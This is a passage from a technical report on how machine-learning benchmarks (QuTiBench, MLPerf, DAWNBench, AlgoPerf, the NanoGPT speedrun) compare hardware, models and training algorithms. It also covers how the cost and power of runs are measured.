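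They also wanted contributors to report the speed of an untuned version and the time spent on tuning, because many customers cannot tune as well as a chipmaker's engineers.

### The GPU and FPGA experiment

To try out the method, Blott and colleagues ran two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the lighter GoogLeNetV1, on the TX2 and the ZCU104. They ran the GPU with 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, in several power modes and with batches of up to 128 images. On the FPGA, they used 8-bit numbers and a ready-made processor design from Deephi, and varied the number of threads that fed it images.

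| | TX2 GPU | ZCU104 FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, trillion operations per second | 1.33 (16-bit) | 4.60 (8-bit) |
| Best measured speed, whole system | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Best measured speed without the initial data transfer | 1.01 | 1.07 |
| Latency | 8 to 1,838.5 ms | 9.65 to 65 ms |

The FPGA was faster on both models, but its best measured speed was only 17% higher than the GPU's, even though its theoretical peak was about 3.5 times as high. The GPU reached 61% of its peak and the FPGA 21%. This result supports the view, shared by Blott and colleagues and MLPerf's designers, that benchmarks need to run whole models.

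The choice of model mattered more than the choice of chip. GoogLeNetV1 needs 3.1 billion operations per image, and both machines processed more than twice as many images per second with it as with ResNet-50. The GPU's latency rose with batch size, from 8 milliseconds to almost two seconds at a batch of 128.

The FPGA was more accurate than the GPU with GoogLeNetV1 and less accurate with ResNet-50. In Vasilciuc's top-1 figures for the models in the group's later study, GoogLeNetV1 scored 69.24% with 8-bit numbers and 66.93% with 16-bit numbers, while ResNet-50 scored 73.29% with 8-bit numbers and 75.14% with 16-bit numbers. Coarser rounding should not raise a network's accuracy by more than two percentage points, so the two versions of GoogLeNetV1 probably had different trained weights. Blott and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy depends on the software framework and on how it prepares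 the images.

If the weights did differ, the FPGA's higher accuracy on GoogLeNetV1 is weak evidence about the chip. MLPerf avoids this problem by giving every entrant the same weights. It is also stricter, as its first inference round required 75.70% accuracy for ResNet-50, which neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit version here reached.

### The larger study

The group later tested more hardware. QuTiBench's website lists nine hardware platforms, 45 trained models and 974 experiments, which produced 9,782 data points. *Benchmarking Neural Networks on Heterogeneous Hardware* (Blott, 2021) describes tests on FPGAs, GPUs, a TPU and a VLIW processor, which carries out several operations packed into one instruction. The models ranged from ResNet-50 to a simple network for reading handwritten digits, in pruned and quantized versions. The tests covered different batch sizes, thread counts and power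 modes, and measured power, latency and throughput at a given accuracy.

The 8-bit ImageNet models that Vasilciuc lists show how much pruning and changing the model can save. The percentages are the pruning settings and roughly match the share of the arithmetic that remains after pruning.

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Operations per image | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, not pruned | 73.29% | 7.7 billion | 25.5 million |
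| ResNet-50, pruned to 80% | 73.30% | 6.5 billion | 23.7 million |
| ResNet-50, pruned to 50% | 69.49% | 3.8 billion | 15.8 million |
| ResNet-50, pruned to 30% | 68.83% | 2.5 billion | 10.1 million |
| GoogLeNetV1 | 69.24% | 3.1 billion | 6.0 million |
| MobileNetV1 | 69.57% | 1.1 billion | 4.2 million |

Light pruning removed 16% of ResNet-50's arithmetic without reducing accuracy, but MLPerf's closed division would still ban it. Pruning the model by half lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. At that level of accuracy, it made more sense to switch to MobileNetV1, which was slightly more accurate than the half-pruned ResNet-50 and needed less than a third of the arithmetic.

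MLPerf partly covers the choice of model because its first inference suite tested both ResNet-50 and MobileNet. A buyer can compare a system's two results to see how much faster the less accurate model runs. But these are only two of many useful points on the accuracy-speed curve. Reddi and colleagues acknowledge that changing accuracy by a few percent can change the computation required by a factor of 5 to 10. Even models with equal accuracy can differ in computation. Two published classifiers, SE-ResNeXt-50 and Xception, both reach about 79% accuracy, but one requires twice as much computation as the other.

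The larger study also shows that chips are hard to compare without a common model. QuTiBench's *Theoretical Analysis of ImageNet* (2020) lists the combinations the group managed to run.

| Hardware | ResNet-50 | GoogLeNetV1 | MobileNetV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Xilinx FPGA boards | 8-bit, and pruned on two boards | 8-bit | 8-bit, on one board |
| NVIDIA TX2 GPU | 16- and 32-bit | 16- and 32-bit | Not run |
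| Google Edge TPU | Not run | 8-bit | 8-bit |
| Intel Neural Compute Stick | 16-bit | Not run | Not run |

No model ran on all four kinds of hardware. According to QuTiBench, the chipmakers' software did not support many combinations of model and hardware. A contest based only on ResNet-50 would have left out the Edge TPU. That supports the objection to a single fixed model. But the Edge TPU and the Neural Compute Stick had no ImageNet model in common, so a reader can compare them on ImageNet only by comparing different networks. The pruned ImageNet models ran only on Xilinx's own boards, so the study can't show whether a GPU would have gained less from pruning.

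Accuracy was also difficult to reproduce. Vasilciuc ran three of Google's EfficientNet classifiers on the Edge TPU and measured latencies within about 0.7 milliseconds of Google's figures. But the smallest model scored 49.27%, where Google reported 77.62%, and the other two also fell far short. An error in either measurement makes a chart of accuracy against speed less reliable. MLPerf reduces the risk of such errors by supplying the scoring script along with the weights.

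### Which criticisms later rules answered

Blott and colleagues complained that MLPerf did not explicitly support quantization. Their comparison used MLPerf's training suite, when the inference tests were still in preparation. The first inference round allowed quantization, so the criticism was soon outdated. Blott's 2021 thesis nevertheless repeats that no existing benchmark supports such optimizations "inherently", which was too strong by then.

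MLPerf's approved list still lacked the 2-bit formats in which the ZCU104 has its highest theoretical speed. How much this matters depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the group's main network scored 86.86% with 2-bit numbers and 87.06% with 32-bit numbers, a negligible loss, though both scores were well below DAWNBench's 94% target. On ImageNet, a harder task, published results that Blott and colleagues cite include a ResNet-50 with weights limited to three values that scored 64.6%, compared with 79.26% at full precision. Banning 2-bit arithmetic therefore hides a real advantage on easy tasks, but few customers would accept such a large loss on ImageNet.

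The closed division's bans on pruning, retraining and changing the model remain open to criticism. The retraining ban makes low precision harder to use, because some networks, like MobileNet, lose too much accuracy unless they are retrained for it. Reddi and colleagues wrote that they might eventually relax the restrictions.

The bans were meant to keep results comparable and to protect small companies without specialist teams. The second aim is a serious answer to the objection that fixed models favour incumbents, because free choice could favour incumbents even more. DAWNBench had already shown how much a better team could gain on the same machine.

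But the bans keep large gains out of the results, such as the 82% speedup that AMD reported from shortening a Llama model. If time were proportional to depth, cutting a fifth of the layers would by itself raise speed by only about 27%, so other changes or the freed memory must have contributed too.

MLPerf's open division allows all of these changes, but its results are hard to compare. In the inference suite, open entrants may change the accuracy target as well as the model, and Reddi and colleagues state that open results are generally not directly comparable with one another or with closed ones. A startup can use the division to show how its chip performs on a network designed for that chip, but a buyer has to work out whether a rival could have done the same. DAWNBench, by contrast, kept the accuracy target fixed, so its entries could be compared as complete solutions, though not as chips.

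### Can one model's speed predict another's?

The objection matters less if a system's speed relative to other systems is usually similar from one model to the next. MLPerf's object detectors provide some evidence of this. As described earlier, the heavy detector was 50 to 60 times slower than the light one on all ten systems that ran both. A buyer who knew a system's speed on one detector could therefore have predicted its speed on the other to within about 10%, by dividing or multiplying by 55.

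The two detectors are similar networks, so this is a fairly easy test. NVIDIA's results for its two Turing chips, given earlier, cover more varied models. Without a time limit, the larger chip was about three times as fast as the smaller one on all five models, so ResNet-50 alone would have given a good estimate of the speedup, even on translation. The time limits widened the range of speedups a little. However, the two chips share a design and software, which makes this an easy test too.

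Systems from different companies varied more. Reddi and colleagues describe one system that lost about half or more of its throughput under a time limit on all three models for which it had results. Another lost about 10% on image models and as much as 40% on translation. The first system's image results would have given a fair idea of its translation speed under a time limit, but the second system's would have been very misleading.

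The largest errors should occur when one model is limited by arithmetic and the other by memory. Vasilciuc's figures allow a roofline comparison of Google's Edge TPU and the TX2. The second model here is the handwritten-digit network, which uses each weight only once per image.

| | Edge TPU, 8-bit | TX2 GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| Memory bandwidth, billion bytes per second | 25.6 | 59.7 |
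| GoogLeNetV1, most images per second | about 1,290 | about 430 |
| Digit network, most images per second | about 2,560 | about 2,980 |

On GoogLeNetV1, both chips are limited by arithmetic, and the Edge TPU should be three times as fast as the GPU. On the digit network, both are limited by memory access, and the GPU should be about 17% faster even though it uses larger numbers. Someone relying on a benchmark that used only image classifiers like GoogLeNetV1 would wrongly expect the Edge TPU to be faster on the digit network.

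These are upper limits, not measurements. The result could change if a chip kept its weights in its own memory or processed many images each time it fetched them. Blott found the theoretical predictions highly effective overall. But Vasilciuc, who compared predictions with measurements as an intern at Xilinx, found that they got the trends right but were somewhat too high, and that they became less accurate as pruning and quantization increased. That is a problem for QuTiBench, which exists largely to compare pruned and quantized models.

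Testing parts of a model is also an imperfect way to predict the speed of the whole. On the TX2, Blott and colleagues found that the average result from short stacks of layers came within 16% of the full ResNet-50's speed. But individual stacks with similar amounts of arithmetic took very different times, probably because they moved different amounts of data, so a test of only one or two layers could be far off. The team could not run the stack tests on the FPGA because its software didn't support them. Many software tools also merge neighbouring layers, which makes it hard to time layers individually.

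This evidence supports using one model to predict the speed of a similar model on similar hardware. It gives little support for using an image classifier to choose between unlike chips for translation, or for any model that spends most of its time waiting for memory, so running several varied tests is much safer than relying on one.

### Longer lists and newer models

Adding benchmark suites does not necessarily add variety. Blott and colleagues compared the models in MLPerf, Fathom, TBD and BenchIP, another suite of neural-network tests. All four included a ResNet trained on ImageNet and either translation or a related language task. DAWNBench also used ImageNet, and its fastest entries used ResNet-50, though entrants could have used another model. If a chip does well on image classification in several of these suites, much of the evidence comes from the same kind of network.

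Blott and colleagues rated MLPerf's coverage of applications as broad and DAWNBench's as narrow. They described DAWNBench as covering only ImageNet, although it also included CIFAR-10 and SQuAD. They rated DeepBench's range of operations as medium and noted that the benchmark could miss delays between layers. None of the existing suites they compared had separate tests for those delays, which level 2 was meant to provide.

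AIBench, from the non-profit International Open Benchmark Council, is an attempt to solve the problem with a longer list. Thiyagalingam, Shankar and colleagues (2021) write in *Scientific Machine Learning Benchmarks* that it covers the work of search engines, social networks and online shops. Its tasks include image generation, text summarization, advertising and several kinds of translation, such as turning images into text. MLPerf's first training and inference rounds had no image generation or summarization.

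A longer list makes it more likely that a buyer will find something close to their own work. It doesn't resolve Blott and colleagues' main complaint, because AIBench also measures how fast a system reaches a fixed target and gives a chip no credit for doing a job better with a model that isn't on the list. Each extra test also makes more work for entrants. Reddi and colleagues had to support five models in four scenarios, 20 versions in all, and said limited resources had kept them from adding speech recognition and recommendation to the first round.

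At the other extreme, a benchmark can let its users choose the models, as in Deep500, a software toolkit for comparing deep-learning systems. Thiyagalingam and colleagues judged its main limitation to be the lack of a representative set of benchmarks. They also found that the work of adapting code to the toolkit had discouraged people from building new benchmarks with it. *Benchmarking Contemporary Deep Learning Hardware and Frameworks* (Dai, 2019) lists relevance, fairness and low cost among the properties of a good benchmark. These properties conflict when users have more freedom to choose models, since a test can become more relevant to each user but also more expensive to enter, with results that are harder to compare.

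MLPerf also answers the objection by replacing its models as the field changes. LoadGen works with any model, so the organizers of the inference suite could do this without rewriting the timing code. Reddi and colleagues planned to add the language model BERT, the recommendation model DLRM and translation with Transformer. The translation model was already outdated in the first inference round in 2019, which used the recurrent GNMT even though MLPerf's training suite had included the more accurate Transformer since 2018.

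Some models stayed in the suite much longer than others. MLPerf suspended its first recommendation test after a single training round because the dataset was too small. ResNet-50 was in the first training round in 2018 and the first inference round in 2019. MLPerf's inference rules still set audit tests for it in 2024, when the network was about nine years old. Keeping it let buyers compare chips across many rounds, but it also gave chipmakers years to tune their products for one classifier.

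QuTiBench had the same problem. Blott and colleagues had planned to add and retire models quickly and to cover training, translation, speech and recommendation. But the larger study covered only inference for image classification, and its models included GoogLeNetV1 from 2014. Letting contributors change the models did not by itself keep the collection up to date, because someone still had to train each new network, adapt it to every chip and check its accuracy.

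## Contests that leave the model or the training algorithm free, 2018 to 2026

QuTiBench let contributors change the model, which made its results hard to compare. MLPerf's open division gives entrants similar freedom but fixes the dataset and the way of measuring quality. AlgoPerf, another MLCommons contest, fixes the models and the chips so that only the training algorithm differs. The public speed records that followed DAWNBench fix the chips and the target but let entrants change almost everything else.

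### MLPerf's open division

The first inference round had 429 open results, 72% of the total. They included the 4-bit arithmetic, substitute models and tighter time limits mentioned earlier. Reddi and colleagues also describe phone chips that ran several accelerators at once in the multistream scenario, where vendors typically used one. Because one team can enter many results, the count is weak evidence of demand for the open division.

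Submitters must document how each open entry departs from the closed rules. This shows a reader what changed, but not how much each change affected the result. Suppose one company runs ResNet-50 in 4-bit arithmetic at 10,000 images per second with 74% accuracy, and a rival runs a smaller network on another chip at 15,000 images per second with 71% accuracy. The rival's lead could come from the chip, the network or the lower accuracy. Neither company has to test the other's combination, so a buyer can't tell how much each of the three contributed.

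Some recent open entries look more like ordinary product results than experiments. In inference round v6.0 in April 2026, AMD submitted results for the video generator Wan-2.2 in the open division. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* points out that this limits comparison with closed results. AMD also quoted a later run at 108% of the speed of NVIDIA's B200 chip, but MLCommons had not verified that figure.

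The software company Red Hat used the open division to run the language model GPT-OSS-120B on eight AMD MI350X chips. It reported 64,293 tokens per second offline, 31% less than the 93,071 in its own entry on eight B200s. The difference is not a reliable comparison of the two machines, because the AMD entry did not have to follow the closed rules, and Red Hat reports a further 20% improvement after the deadline.

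Both models were also in the closed division, so an entry may be labelled open only because it failed to meet a closed-division rule and was moved during review, not because it tried a new idea. AMD's shortened Llama 3.1 405B, described earlier, is closer to the open division's original purpose.

### How AlgoPerf isolates the training algorithm

Neither MLPerf division is much help to someone choosing an optimizer. The closed division fixes the optimizer, which is why Google could not submit its fastest ResNet-50 run there. In the open division, entrants can change the optimizer, but they can also change the model and the machine, so the results don't isolate the optimizer's effect.

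Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) proposed AlgoPerf in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* to end what they called a "cycle of hype and abandonment" around new training algorithms. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reported the first AlgoPerf competition in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*. They wrote that earlier comparisons had often used weak baselines, ignored the resources needed for tuning, or changed the model along with the optimizer.

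AlgoPerf's organizers ran every entry themselves on the same type of machine, with eight NVIDIA V100 GPUs. Each entry had to train eight models, called workloads.

| Task | Model | Target | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on adverts | Small DLRM | Loss of 0.1237 | 2.1 hours |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | U-Net | Similarity score of 0.7237 | 2.5 hours |
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50 | 77.4% accuracy | 17.5 hours |
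| Classifying ImageNet photographs | Vision transformer | 77.3% accuracy | 21.5 hours |
| Recognizing speech | Conformer | 8.6% of words wrong | 17.0 hours |
| Recognizing speech | DeepSpeech | 12.0% of words wrong | 15.4 hours |
| Predicting properties of molecules | Graph neural network | 0.281 mAP | 5.1 hours |
| Translation | Transformer | 30.8 BLEU | 13.4 hours |

An entry consists of four pieces of code, which update the weights, set up the optimizer's internal state, choose the examples for each minibatch, and set the minibatch size. Only the minibatch size may be set separately for each workload, so the rest of the algorithm has to be the same for MRI scans and translation.

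To discourage entrants from tailoring their algorithms to these eight models, the organizers also drew one altered model, a held-out variant, for each of the six datasets after the entries were final. The translation variant, for example, had different activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers), and the ResNet-50 variant started from differently scaled weights. An entry that trained the standard model but failed on its variant lost its score for that workload.

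A new optimizer can look fast just because its inventor tried hundreds of settings, so AlgoPerf also accounts for tuning, through two sets of rules with separate leaderboards.

- **External tuning.** The entrant supplies a range of hyperparameters, or a list of five settings, that must serve for all the workloads. The organizers try five settings on each workload and keep the fastest time. They do this five times with different random seeds, and the median counts.
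- **Self-tuning.** The algorithm gets one run and has to do any tuning during it, on the clock. The time budget is three times as long, and the median of five repeats counts.

The final score depends on how close an entry comes to the fastest one on each workload. AlgoPerf plots the share of workloads that an entry finishes within 1 to 4 times the fastest time, and the score is the area under that curve, scaled so that 1 is perfect. This works out as an average over the eight workloads of

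(4 − r) ÷ 3

where r is the entry's time divided by the fastest time. A workload scores zero if the entry misses the target or takes more than four times as long as the fastest. The eventual winner was fastest on two workloads, which earned 1 each. It took 2.4 times as long as the fastest entry on translation, which earned about 0.53, and it did not reach the ResNet-50 target reliably, which earned nothing. Its average was 0.78.

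### The first AlgoPerf competition

Ten teams submitted 18 entries, and MLCommons could score 15 of them. Under external tuning, five entries beat the baseline, which was NadamW, a well-tuned version of the standard Adam optimizer. A team from Meta won with Distributed Shampoo, which scored 0.78 against the baseline's 0.57. It also took about 28% less time on average, with times measured as shares of the time budget, but the saving varied widely.

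| Workload | Baseline | Distributed Shampoo | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 57% |
| Vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 53% |
| MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 35% |
| Advert clicks | 0.94 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 13% |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | Missed | Missed | None |

Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, according to how large that weight's recent gradients have been. Shampoo also takes account of how the gradients of different weights in a layer vary together. If G is the matrix of gradients for a layer, Shampoo keeps running totals L of GGᵀ and R of GᵀG, and its basic update is

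L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

This takes more computation per step, so Shampoo trains faster only if it reduces the number of steps enough to compensate. AlgoPerf measures wall-clock time, so the result shows that Shampoo was faster overall on these models.

The smallest savings are less certain because Distributed Shampoo ran in PyTorch and the baseline ran in JAX. Kasimbeg and colleagues found early in the project that the two software frameworks could differ in speed by as much as 60% on the same workload. JAX's version of one recurrent layer took twice as long as PyTorch's until the team rewrote it. By the time of the competition, most differences were within 12%, and neither framework was faster overall. A 12% difference is still larger than the savings on translation and DeepSpeech, but it cannot explain the savings on the vision transformer or the molecular workload.

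ResNet-50, the most studied model in the list, was the hardest to train to its target. Only Google's Generalized Adam reached it reliably, possibly because it could fall back on plain gradient descent with momentum, an older method that many ResNet recipes use. The baseline and Distributed Shampoo both reached the target at least once in five attempts, but fewer than the required three times. DAWNBench accepted a single successful run, so it would have recorded a time for both.

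Only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline under self-tuning, scoring 0.85 to the baseline's 0.82 and training about 8% faster. It replaces the usual planned decline in the learning rate with a form of averaging, so the user does not have to decide in advance how long training will last. It was also about 10% faster than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both could train, even though that baseline had five tries at each. This may be the more useful of the two wins for a small team with one machine.

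Because scoring was relative, one very fast entry could reduce its rivals' scores. CASPR Adaptive trained the molecule model so quickly that several rivals exceeded the limit of four times the fastest time. They scored zero on a workload they had completed, but would have scored above zero if CASPR Adaptive had not entered. The top rankings were still stable, and dropping any one workload changed a winner in only one case.

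Without the held-out variants, only CASPR and another entry, Amos, would have changed places in the ranking. The variants may still have discouraged overfitting, but Kasimbeg and colleagues thought they weren't worth running and recommended replacing them with one or two new workloads, such as a language model that predicts the next word. The first competition had no such model, which is its most serious gap for anyone training a chatbot.

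The computing time needed for scoring was another reason to simplify. Scoring everything took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machines, and one external-tuning entry took almost 3,500 hours, or 145 days on a single machine. Google donated the computing time. Some of its staff both organized and entered the contest, though they could not win prize money.

MLCommons later archived these results as v0.5 and started a new leaderboard, whose entries include revised versions of Schedule-Free AdamW. Researchers have also used the benchmark outside the competition. For example, *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* uses it to score methods that set their own learning rate.

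### The speed records

AlgoPerf fixes the models so that improvements can be credited to the training algorithm. People who chase speed records are usually willing to change both the model and the algorithm. Jordan's 3.29-second CIFAR-10 run of 2024, described earlier, used about a twenty-fourth of the GPU time of the last DAWNBench record, but some of that gain came from a newer and faster chip.

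Jordan also started the NanoGPT speedrun, which removes this difficulty by having all entrants use the same chips. They train a small language model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using a machine with eight NVIDIA H100s. The early rules, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, set the model's size at 124 million active parameters (weights) and the target at a validation loss of 3.28. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 27 equally likely next tokens.

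The NanoGPT speedrun started in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. About eight months later the record was around three minutes, some 15 times faster. It kept falling, although a commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* had assumed that progress was over. Wang (2026) reported in June that Recursive, a group working on using AI to improve AI, had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times as fast as the starting point on the same chips.

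The post on the 20% drop in 2025 gives rough estimates of the time each change saved. By those estimates, changes to the model and the training method saved about 19 seconds in total, and engineering saved about 9 seconds.

| Change | Kind | Rough saving |
|---|---|---|
| Varying how far back the model looks in the text | Model and training | 4 s |
| Using several minibatch sizes | Model and training | 4 s |
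| Aligning training samples with the starts of documents | Model and training | 3 s |
| Removing part of the first layer | Model and training | 1.5 s |
| Faster attention software (Flash Attention 3) | Engineering | 3 s |
| Fetching data while the chips compute | Engineering | 1.5 s |

MLPerf's closed division would allow the two engineering changes but ban at least the removal of part of a layer. So about two-thirds of this improvement came from work that a fixed-model benchmark mostly excludes. The estimates are approximate, and the changes may interact, but the gap is large enough that the excluded work probably still accounts for most of the improvement.

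The June 2026 improvement was only 3%, and gains this small could be due to luck, a problem that also affected DAWNBench. Prime Intellect, an AI company, describes a newer track of the speedrun in which results must clear a statistical threshold, so that nobody can win by picking a lucky random seed. This track fixes the model and the data and leaves only the optimizer and related settings free, much as AlgoPerf does. Unlike AlgoPerf, it counts training steps instead of time, so an optimizer with very slow steps could win.

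Researchers also use the speedrun to test how well AI agents can do research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* turned the speedrun's records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent starts from the previous record's code and tries to reproduce the next improvement, sometimes with hints that range from pseudocode to a description like one in a research paper. Prime Intellect has since run agents on the optimizer track to look for new improvements.

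Parameter Golf, a 2026 OpenAI contest, reverses the speedrun's design by fixing the training time and scoring the model's quality. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, a run on the main leaderboard has ten minutes, and the compressed model and its code must fit in 16 megabytes. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. It is measured after the model is compressed, so any quality lost when the weights are rounded counts against the entry. The starting entry of March 2026 scored 1.2244. This design avoids having to choose a quality target, but it rewards whatever learns fastest in ten minutes.

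### What each design can credit

| Contest | Fixed | Free | What a better result can be credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf closed division | Model, data, quality target, most of the training method | Chips, software, a few hyperparameters | The system |
| MLPerf open division | Data and quality measure | Model, method, chips, software; for inference, also the accuracy target | The whole entry |
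| DAWNBench | Data and quality target | Model, method, chips, software | The whole entry |
| AlgoPerf | Models, data, targets, chips | Training algorithm and its tuning | The algorithm, as coded |
| NanoGPT speedrun, main track | Data, target loss, chips | Layers, method, software | Model design, method and software together |
| NanoGPT speedrun, optimizer track | Model, data, target loss | Optimizer and its settings | Progress per step, not speed |
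| Parameter Golf | Training time and file size | Model and method | Model design, method and compression together |

Kasimbeg and colleagues note that a contest can only time a particular implementation of an algorithm, so AlgoPerf's result applies to the algorithm "as coded". The result also depends on the chips, which the contest fixes. Shampoo's extra matrix calculations take a different share of the time on a V100 than on a newer GPU, so Shampoo's lead could grow or shrink on other hardware.

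### Whether the gains carried over to larger models

The clearest success is Muon, an optimizer that Jordan developed through these speed contests. NVIDIA reports that developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two leading open models thousands of times larger than the one in the speedrun. Muon takes the running average of a layer's gradients and adjusts it so that the update is equally strong in every direction, rather than dominated by a few. This takes only a short series of matrix multiplications, which accelerators perform quickly.

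Muon is closely related to Shampoo, AlgoPerf's winner. Any gradient matrix can be written as G = USVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and S holds the strength of each. If Shampoo's two running totals contained only the latest gradient, its update would reduce to UVᵀ, which keeps the same directions but sets every strength to one. Muon computes approximately this update from a running average of gradients. Similar methods therefore did well in two contests with different rules, one with eight fixed models and one with a single model that entrants could redesign, which is better evidence for this kind of update than either result alone.

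Whether Muon saves time depends on the job. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on two small language models and two image tasks, using five random seeds for each.

| Test | Muon's gain for the same data | Muon's gain for the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest language model | 3.3% | −7.0% |
| Small language model | 4.5% | −3.4% |
| Images, balanced classes | 17.0% | 19.7% |
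| Images, uneven classes | 22.4% | 22.3% |

The gains are improvements in validation loss averaged over the run. The two language models learned more from each example with Muon, but its steps took so much longer that AdamW was ahead for the same training time. By the time limit, AdamW's lead on the larger model had narrowed to 0.7%, which could be due to chance. Muon would have won all four tests if they had been scored by steps instead of time.

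The slowdown seems to matter less for large models. NVIDIA trained Kimi K2 and a 30-billion-parameter model with both optimizers on its GB300 NVL72 system, and throughput was only very slightly lower with Muon. Its engineers had optimized the software for Muon. Large runs also usually process far more text between updates, so the optimizer should take a smaller share of the time.

Schedule-Free AdamW did not carry over as easily. *ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) reports that the method had performed strongly on language models only at small scales and needed several fixes for larger models and minibatches. The admission is more credible because Defazio helped invent the method. The repaired version greatly outperformed a common learning-rate schedule in Defazio's tests.

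Less is known about the speedrun's many smaller tricks. When the post on the 2025 records appeared, many of these tricks had not been published outside the contest's own code, so a team planning a large run had little evidence about which would still help. Some may suit only very short training. Conversely, Defazio found Schedule-Free methods most effective in long runs, so a race of a minute or two would not reveal their advantage.

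## Money and energy as measures, 2017 to 2026

Most benchmark results are times, which a team can usually shorten by using more chips. From 2017, DAWNBench also ranked entries by cost in dollars. MLPerf publishes no prices, but it has rules for measuring electricity use. Chipmakers use its results to make their own claims about cost.

### How DAWNBench priced a run

DAWNBench calculated the cost of a run by multiplying its length by the public hourly rate for the cloud machines it used. Fast.ai's ImageNet run of April 2018 took just under three hours on one Amazon machine and is listed at $72.40 on Stanford DAWN's leaderboard, or $24.48 an hour. Google's cheapest ResNet-50 run took three times as long, at 8 hours 53 minutes, but cost less, $58.53 according to Petrik, because the TPU machine rented for only about $6.59 an hour.

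A dollar figure lets a reader compare a GPU with a TPU without deciding how many of one equal the other. But Coleman and colleagues applied it only to hardware in the public cloud, so entries run on a team's own machine had no cost figure. The two fastest SQuAD training entries on Stanford DAWN's final leaderboard ran on consumer graphics cards, one of them in a developer's own computer. Neither appears in the cost ranking, though they may have been among the cheapest ways to train the model.

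Hardware owners can estimate a price from what the same hours would have cost to rent. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* does this for a research cluster and values 810,100 GPU-hours at about $2.7 million, or $3.33 each. The page describes the figure as an estimate because the cluster's records show that a job used a GPU but not which model. The figure is also a rental price, which may be far from what the university paid to buy and run the machines.

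The organizers had a reasonable case for using a stable price, but their ban on discounted spot prices changed the cost ranking as well as the totals. At the roughly $25 that Howard reported paying, fast.ai would have come first instead of third, ahead of the official winner, Google's $49.30 AmoebaNet run. Howard also noted that Google's equivalent discount did not seem to cover TPUs.

List prices also change, which changes the cost of running the same code on the same machine. *Benchmarking Modern GPUs for Maximum Cloud Cost Efficiency in Deep Learning*, a blog post from the month DAWNBench opened, discusses a 36% cut in the price of cloud GPU machines and suggests that it might make GPUs better value than CPUs again.

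A fall in cost over several years therefore has several causes. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the cost of reaching DAWNBench's ImageNet target fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, because of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware. It found that the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach that accuracy fell only about tenfold, so much of the saving probably came from causes other than better algorithms. The fall in cost is 88-fold if measured from $1,112.64, the figure Petrik gives for the organizers' best starting entry.

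### Why MLPerf publishes no price

Mattson and colleagues wanted to show the scale of each system beside its time, but concluded that no single measure of cost or power would work for all of them. Some entrants rent cloud machines, some own their hardware, and some enter prototypes that have no price because they are not yet for sale. A company that owns its cluster may have negotiated a price that it keeps secret.

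For cloud systems, MLPerf's developers devised a substitute called cloud scale, calculated from the number of host processors (the ordinary CPUs that feed the accelerators), the amount of host memory, and the number and type of accelerators. They checked it against the prices of three major cloud providers and found that it tracked cost closely. Reporting it was optional in the first two training rounds, v0.5 and v0.6.

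With cloud scale, a sale or a price war would not change an old result, but someone had to decide how much each type of accelerator counted, which is hard for a chip that no cloud offers. For on-premises systems, Mattson and colleagues planned to measure power instead.

### What a faster run costs

Without an official price, a reader can still compare costs by multiplying the number of chips by the training time. In Training v6.0, CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, entered systems of three sizes in the test that trains DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts language model with 671 billion parameters. MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* gives the times. The last column uses an invented price of $5 per GPU-hour.

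| GPUs | Time to train | GPU-hours | Cost at $5 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 min | 189 | $945 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 min | 211 | $1,055 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 min | 276 | $1,379 |

Going from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs made training 1.79 times as fast, and doubling again to 8,192 made it a further 1.53 times as fast. CoreWeave calls this "near-linear scaling", which is fair for the first doubling but generous for the second. Each minute saved took about 9 extra GPU-hours in the first doubling and about 61 in the second. At any flat price per GPU-hour, the fastest run costs about 46% more than the slowest.

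*ImageNet in 18 Minutes Using Public Cloud* (2019), a set of slides by a DAWNBench entrant, gives an optimistic version of this calculation, in which a customer gets the result faster for the same money if speed grows in proportion to the number of machines and the cloud company bills by the second. Speed did not grow in proportion in CoreWeave's results, and a customer who has to reserve a cluster for a month is not billed by the second.

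A customer would also pay for the untimed preparation described earlier. If each of these clusters spent 20 minutes on it, the largest would use about 3.4 times as many GPU-hours in total as the smallest, compared with 1.46 times when only the timed run is counted.

### How MLPerf measures power

DAWNBench's organizers hoped to add power as a measure, according to Stanford DAWN's launch announcement, but the final leaderboards did not include it. MLPerf did add power, and *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes different methods for measuring it in inference and training.

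For inference on servers and edge devices (computers that run models outside a data centre), a SPEC-approved meter measures the electricity that the whole machine draws. A second computer, called the Director, synchronizes its clock with the machine's, starts the test and records the meter's readings. A trial run finds the highest current and voltage, so that the team can set the meter to a narrower and more accurate range for the real run. The measurement covers only the time when the model is answering queries, and lasts at least 60 seconds. If the work finishes sooner, the machine repeats it. MLPerf then divides speed by average power:

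samples per joule = (samples per second) ÷ watts

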